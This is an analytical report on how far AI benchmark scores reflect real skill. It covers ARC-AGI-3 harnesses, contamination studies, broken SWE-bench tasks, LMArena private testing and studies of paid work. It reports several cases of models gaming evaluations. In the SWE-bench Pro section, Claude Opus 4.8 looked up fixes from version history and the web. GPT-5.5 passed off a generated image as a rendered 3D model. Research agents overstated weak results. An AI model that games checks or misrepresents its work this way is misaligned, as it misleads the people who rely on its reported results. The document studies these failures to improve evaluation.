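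ARC stores each grid as numbers, and each number stands for a colour. When ARC Prize gave a model such a grid without naming the benchmark or explaining the code, the model used the right colours in its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 3 and calls the problem "knowledge overfitting". The correct colours show that ARC material is well represented in the model's training data. They do not show how many points the model gained from that material, or that Google included it on purpose, since the public tasks and much discussion of them are on the web.

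### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. People can solve every game, but the best models scored below 1% at launch, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

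Scores rose quickly over the next six months. The table sets results from ARC Prize's standard test beside Epoch's index for the same models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 154.6 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | — | 62.7% |

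Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models have almost the same index. With a slope of 0.15, the difference corresponds to 11 index points, or about nine months of progress. Part of this apparent spike for Anthropic came from the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which condenses the model's history into a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output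 tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because it had just lost the record to Anthropic. But François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he said that harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, while general settings that any customer can use are fair. He also acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less equal.

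ARC Prize then began to report two results, one for each of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

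| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness is equivalent to a gain of 25 index points, given a slope of 0.15. That is more than three times the 7-point spike in the earlier example, so a residual means little unless the models were tested under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

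Some of the unevenness could arise because scores rise steeply with capability. ARC Prize found that once a model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could do so efficiently. Understanding a game therefore brings most of the score at once, so a small increase in capability could take a model from failing most games to solving most of them.

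ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026 include GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These may not be Standard scores, so they should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models in the same list suggest how uneven gains may be, since skill at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles evidently does not carry over to ARC-AGI-3's games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%.

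The leading laboratories may also have trained on similar games. Twenty-five games are public, and a program can easily generate and score new ones, much as the RLVE team did with its 400 environments. No laboratory has said whether it trained on such games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says only that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

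### Chess and robotics

Chess is an older and simpler case, in which a company disclosed what it had added to the data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, mentions that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games recorded as lists of moves. OpenAI selected for good play by keeping only games between players rated at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. The size of the effect on GPT-4's chess is unknown without a version trained on other games, or on none, for comparison.

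Having the data did not guarantee that a model could use it. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight had language models play against a chess program on its easiest setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old OpenAI model that simply continues text, played well, while the company's newer chat models played terribly. GPT-4o improved a great deal when the prompt included examples and asked it to repeat the game so far before choosing a move. The chat format had apparently kept it from using a skill it learned in pre-training. Chess was not a headline benchmark for these models, so a choice of data can make a model unusually good at one task even when no one is training towards a benchmark.

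Until very recently, the leading models were weaker at robotics than at other skills, and some still are. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on RoboDojo Sim, a benchmark of simulated robotics, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. The benchmark's difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the two low scores. On a slope of 0.15, Astra is about 10 index points behind Fable 5.2 in robotics, compared with about 1 point on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE and 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. However, Anthropic ran the robotics test itself, and given the history of ARC-AGI-3, Astra might do better in a harness that suited it.

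The same table shows how uneven the gains from one model to the next can be. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out about ten weeks apart, and the usual gain over that time is about 3 points.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in index points, at a slope of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 10.5 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 6.5 |
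| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 4.7 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 2.7 |

The real slopes differ between benchmarks, so these conversions are rough. Anthropic also chose which benchmarks to show, and it had reason to prefer those with large gains. Even so, a fourfold range is hard to explain by noise alone. Anthropic does not say what it changed in training, so the jump in robotics could have come from new robotics tasks or from something else, such as better vision, which would also help with charts.

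### Targeting and its rivals

Models' skill at coding is weak evidence about what causes spikes, because every explanation predicts it. Laboratories buy more tasks for coding than for most skills, programs can check the answers, and the web is full of code. Differences between companies are more informative, because some of the possible causes are the same for all of them.

Ease of checking is one of these. A program can verify a mathematical answer as easily at Anthropic as at OpenAI, so checkability cannot explain why Claude models were relatively weak at mathematics, one of the easiest subjects to check. Checkability was also not enough to produce high scores on ARC-AGI-3, where a program computes every score and the best models began below 1%. Simulated robotics is probably another example, since a simulator can usually detect whether an object ended up in the right place.

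Coverage in the pre-training data explains some differences between skills better. Text about programming is plentiful, while text that teaches a model to control a robot arm is rare, and OpenAI's models seem to have improved at chess when it added chess games to the data. Coverage explains differences between companies less convincingly, because they all start from much the same public web. Their data is not identical, though. Google owns YouTube, and access to more video could help its models with images even if no team aimed at a vision benchmark.

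Benchmark difficulty is also the same for all models. It can explain why several companies' scores rose sharply on ARC-AGI-3 within a few months, but not why models with similar indexes have different strengths. Those differences remain the best evidence in the public scores that developers' choices matter, but they don't show that developers targeted benchmarks. Anthropic could have produced the same profile by training for the work of customers who buy coding agents, without looking at SWE-bench Verified.

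To distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, Epoch suggests taking a benchmark of some unusual skill, absent from training data, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders do not know which skills are unusual for a model whose training data is secret. ARC-AGI-3 came close to meeting the conditions at its launch, and models that led on almost every other benchmark failed it. This favours the contingent world, but less strongly than it seemed to in March, because a harness that discarded the models' reasoning caused some of the failure.

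## How much of a higher score is not a gain in skill?

Scores can be more uneven than the skills behind them, because memorised answers and practice with a format inflate some scores more than others. Researchers have found almost no inflation for some models and benchmarks, and a gap of nearly 20 points for others.

### New questions of the same kind

One way to detect memorised answers is to write new questions that match the benchmark's in style and difficulty, then test models on both sets. A model that relies partly on remembered answers should do worse on the new set, while one that has learned the skill should score about the same on both.

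Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The team, at the data company Scale AI, paid people to write problems without help from language models. Each writer received three GSM8K problems as examples and a required number of solution steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and called the set GSM1k.

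The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team checked this in several ways. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from the new set and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two early models whose training data predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

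The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. At a score of 80%, the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is about 1.6 points, so a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorised some of the questions, though the relationship was only moderate.

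The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a matched test can show no inflation even when the training data was full of test questions, because memorised answers add points only on problems the model could not otherwise solve.

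Even the inflated scores mostly reflected real skill. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k's new problems.

Developers can also look for test questions in their own data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and AIME 2025, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A check like this covers the tasks a team adds, but the base model's pre-training data may already have included the test questions.

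### Equal practice before the test

A model can benefit from practising a kind of question without seeing any of the test's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They give every model the same practice before testing it to make comparisons fair.

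"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models with the same pre-training compute, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, probably because the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar material.

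Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. ARC and HellaSwag normally use "cloze" scoring, which treats the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. If newer models led because they knew more, they should have led in both formats.

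Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU therefore came from handling the multiple-choice format better. The lead on GSM8K is harder to interpret, because 600,000 practice problems can teach mathematics as well as format. Someone using the models as they are would still get better answers from the newer ones.

Before equal practice, the Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far the best scores at each level of compute had risen since November 2023, and equal practice cut that improvement to about a sixth of its size.

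A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. Giving every model the same practice before testing raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this raised how often two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better from 76% to 88%. With equal practice, a single component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

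This result suggests that models often look uneven because they were trained on different things. It also fits the idea that a single ability underlies most scores, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the team trained a separate copy of each model for every benchmark, so no single copy had all the skills at once, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

### Impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified

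OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, then keeping 500 that seemed sound. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour beyond what was described. The description of one task in the mathematics library SymPy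 covers one fault, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If passing them requires outside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks may have caused most of the remaining failures. Heiner, who works for the data supplier Surge, calls such a limit a "defect ceiling".

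GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a model had to guess the missing detail in each of the 82 faulty tasks, with a 5% chance of being right each time, it would pass about four. The 31 passes therefore suggest that GPT-5.2 had information that was not in the task descriptions. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

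This knowledge doesn't have to come from the benchmark. An experienced Django programmer might also remember the release notes, and a model can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. But knowing how old bugs were fixed doesn't help with fixing new ones.

Faulty tests can therefore make a model with a better memory look more skilled at programming. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 376 of the 418 other tasks. If one remembers nothing and fails all the faulty tasks, it scores 75.2%. If the other also passes 31 faulty tasks from memory, it scores 81.4%, about six points higher despite being no more skilled.

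OpenAI also tested directly for memorised material by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns and with varied approaches. Gemini reproduced one task's description and exact fix from the task's ID. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled a fix from a short hint. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks each could recall or how much that raised its score.

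Heiner similarly says that Anthropic's Opus, given the start of a SWE-bench Verified prompt, reproduces the rest and can also reproduce answers. He says Surge compared this with the model's recall of other material from the same repositories, which is a sensible control because a model may recall a popular project well without having been trained on the benchmark. He also alleges that Anthropic's model card for Opus 4.8 gives a SWE-bench score without disclosing the contamination. These claims come from one vendor, Surge, which sells training data and runs a competing benchmark.

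OpenAI has an interest too, because it competes on the benchmarks it audits and can gain from discrediting one that a rival leads. It also chose which tasks to audit based on where its own model, o3, failed, so it would have missed any faults in the tasks o3 solved. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had made, and some of the most damaging evidence concerned its own model. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although Epoch has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath.

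### The replacement had the same problem

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI had searched for memorised material and found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

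This time an automated filter examined the whole public set and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an individual's earlier audit of the full benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

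Some of the faults raise scores. An incomplete fix can pass when the tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. The engineers cleared only 482 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they counted as broken. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of these. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with unreasonably strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions. By the agents' count, the minimum is 26. In those cases the model may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered it or looked it up.

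Looking up the fix is a form of reward hacking. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a study published in June by Cursor, a coding-tool company. Cursor reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor reran the benchmark with the version history sealed and web access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Cursor's experiment is a kind of matched test for 2026 that keeps the tasks but removes the easiest routes to the answers. If Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, those successes accounted for about 55 points of its score, yet the score fell by only 14 points when Opus could no longer look up the fixes. It could evidently solve most of those tasks anyway, so counting copied answers would greatly exaggerate how much copying raised the score. But blocking web access does not remove what a model memorised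 in training, so the 73.0% Opus scored in the restricted test may still be too high. Cursor also sells its own coding model, whose score dropped similarly in the same test.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already removed SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

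### A grader that hides a difference

Heiner gives an example of a grader that makes a strong model look weak. In a task from AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work, an agent has to enter a phone number. The grader accepts only one format, which the instruction does not specify. Two Anthropic models, the small Haiku and the much stronger Fable, both score 20%. Haiku fails because it makes mistakes, but Heiner says that Fable gets the task right 80% of the time and loses marks for the number's format.

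The figures are for this one task. They fit a case where Fable used four formats equally often and the grader accepted only one, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. RL with the same grader could then raise Fable's score from 20% to 80% just by teaching it the accepted format. To anyone who saw only the scores, this would look like a large, sudden gain in office skills.

### Choosing which model the voters see

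LMArena's leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, has no answers to memorise. A user asks a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. Developers can enter unreleased models under invented names.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that LMArena let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten between January and March.

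Choosing the best of several versions inflates the score, just as choosing the best of 20 datasets does. To show the effect, the team, which includes researchers from Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With errors that large, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points higher than it should. The team also entered two versions of a larger model that differed slightly in their strengths. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

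LMArena replied that it publishes only the scores of models that companies release. Willison objects that a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest. LMArena's reply addresses luck better than style, because a lucky rating should fall as the released model collects new votes, but a version that wins because voters like its style will keep its advantage.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes some of the study's figures. It rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, saying that the numbers behind it had nothing to do with the arena. The size of the effect is unclear, since Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for 20 versions in another. LMArena also says that open models make up 40.9% of the arena, compared with 8.8% in the study.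 Much of this difference is a matter of definition, because the study's figure covers only models whose developers also publish their code and data. Adding models with downloadable parameters brings its total to 38.6%.

Private versions also provide data, because each one receives questions from real users. To test how useful this data is, the team fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. It had learned to give the kind of answer that arena users prefer, which is a real but narrow improvement.

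Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the arena in early April 2025, but users who tried it were puzzled to find it worse than models ranked below it. According to a TechCrunch report cited in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a slightly different version that was "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI published that version's answer to "what time is it?", which included bold text, emojis and several bulleted options. The votes may have accurately measured how much people liked the arena version, but they were poor evidence about the model Meta released.

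### Which scores still mean something

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are no longer useful for ranking the best models, because a lead of a few points on either could come from memory or from a lucky guess at what a faulty test requires. Large rises are better evidence of a gain in skill. With its main sources of answers blocked, Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, about 50 points above the best score eight months before OpenAI's audit, 23.3%. Looking up answers therefore explains at most about 14 points of the 64-point rise from 23.3% to 87.1%. Answers memorised in training may explain more of the rise, but neither audit measured how much.

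MMLU is a poor way to compare base models from different developers unless they all get the same practice or the test uses cloze scoring. The arena cannot separate models with close ratings, though a gap of 100 points is probably too large to be luck. GSM8K passed its test for the leading models of 2024, but by then they scored over 95%, so it could no longer distinguish between them.

These studies did not examine FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI, so they are not evidence for or against those benchmarks. Keeping tasks private, as OpenAI does with GDPval, makes memorised answers less likely but doesn't prevent training on similar tasks, which ARC Prize believes happened with its first two benchmarks.

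The clearest cases of inflated scores are in mathematics, coding and exam questions, for which many problems and solutions are on the web. These are also among the areas where models appear strongest, so inflated scores may explain some of the unevenness between a model's skills. On SWE-bench Pro, however, most of the rise in scores remained when Cursor blocked the easiest ways to copy.

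## Do benchmark gains carry over to paid work?

A model can earn a high score on SWE-bench Verified without memorising anything and still be less useful at work than the score suggests, because the benchmark leaves out most of what a repair involves at work. Each task supplies a written description of one fault, a copy of the code and a set of tests, and the model succeeds if its edit passes the tests. The manager of an online shop, by contrast, may tell a programmer only that some customers can't pay. The programmer then has to find out what goes wrong and for whom, and whether the manager wants a quick repair today or a lasting one next month. The repair has to fit code that colleagues have written over ten years, under conventions that nobody wrote down, and a colleague has to read it before it goes live.

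Scores also leave out the cost of checking, which can decide whether a model saves any time. If a task takes a person *H* hours, the model's attempt is good enough with probability *p*, and judging the attempt takes *r* hours, then trying the model first takes an expected

*r* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

hours, assuming that a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the whole task. This is less than *H* only if *r* is less than *p* × *H*. When a model succeeds half the time on a seven-hour task, checking can take up to three and a half hours. When it succeeds 2.5% of the time on a 29-hour task, checking can take only about 43 minutes.

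### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

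The maintainers also judged 47 of the original human fixes and would have accepted only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores on the automatic tests were on average 24 points higher than these adjusted scores, compared with 35 points higher without the adjustment. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about seven points. If the true figure were 61%, the adjusted gap would fall to about 20 points.

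Some of the rejected patches did not fix the fault, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality, a difference that does not show in the benchmark score.

The gap may be smaller in practice because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The team also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests, though some correct fixes fail them. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. Adjusted acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference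 shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when the team compared only models that had led the field at release.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

The same models score very differently on two benchmarks of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. One project was a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Graders decide whether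 a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Usual output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, videos, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
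| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from Brand and Burnham's (2026) *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an Epoch AI comparison of such benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) has run its own version of GDPval on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. Its AI judge compares models only with one another, so the ratings don't show how the models compare with professionals. The later Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model, a difference of less than one project.

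GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval in its strongest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The evidence is against project length as the cause of this gap. The Center for AI Safety found that models are no less likely to succeed on projects that take professionals longer. Models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. On APEX Agents, Mercor's benchmark of law, consulting and banking, tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. Mercor had revised those tasks to make them hard for models and placed them among irrelevant files.

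Unclear instructions don't explain the difference either, because both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the information each task needs. This does make both benchmarks easier than a job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions left out some of the context.

The kind of output matters more. Graders of the Remote Labor Index view the work in a web browser, so the benchmark favours visual and audio projects and excludes work such as back-end programming. Models are weaker at visual and audio work than at text. The early tests also disadvantaged the models by giving them one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop, for instance, does not run on the Linux desktop the models used.

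For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. Some of the rise since February, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with 4.2%, must therefore come from the harness. But Fable 5 scored 15.8%, nearly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3% in a similar harness, though its spending limit was $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more. At 15.8%, trying the model first saves a client time on an average project if checking the work takes less than about 4.6 hours, up from 43 minutes at launch.

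Checking this work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, which human graders had given a combined score of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to be rendered from a 3D model, but that model had no textures and a malformed shape. A judge catches this only if it opens the 3D file and can operate the software.

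### Research questions without a score

The agents in PostTrainBench had ten hours to raise a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to raise. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question and had $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and access to the open web. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

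The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets they had made or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

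The agents failed despite receiving feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and carried on in the same direction. Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are unlikely to be specific to one model or one piece of agent software.

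### More code, and somewhat more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one software company, where programmers used AI models as assistants, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

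Part of that rise had causes other than AI tools. To isolate the tools' effect, the team compared each developer's output before and after adopting them, relative to colleagues in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two more cautious methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

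The changes did not get smaller, as they would have if developers had split their work to meet the target. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low, which is some evidence against a sudden loss of quality, but the study did not measure defects or the value of the extra code. The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged it, so most firms would probably gain less.

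In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected both coding activity and published software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier, and estimated how output changed after each developer adopted the tools. Developers who used every generation of tools made 180% more commits (saved code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

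The team explains the falling numbers by human bottlenecks. Code becomes a product only after people have reviewed it, combined it with other changes and decided to publish it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. In a single stage of production with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, that elasticity gives

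*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*L*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the code, *L* the human effort and *Y* the output, all starting at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *L* stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The developer data comes mostly from public projects and leaves out much of the software that companies write for themselves.

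### Where better models proved more useful

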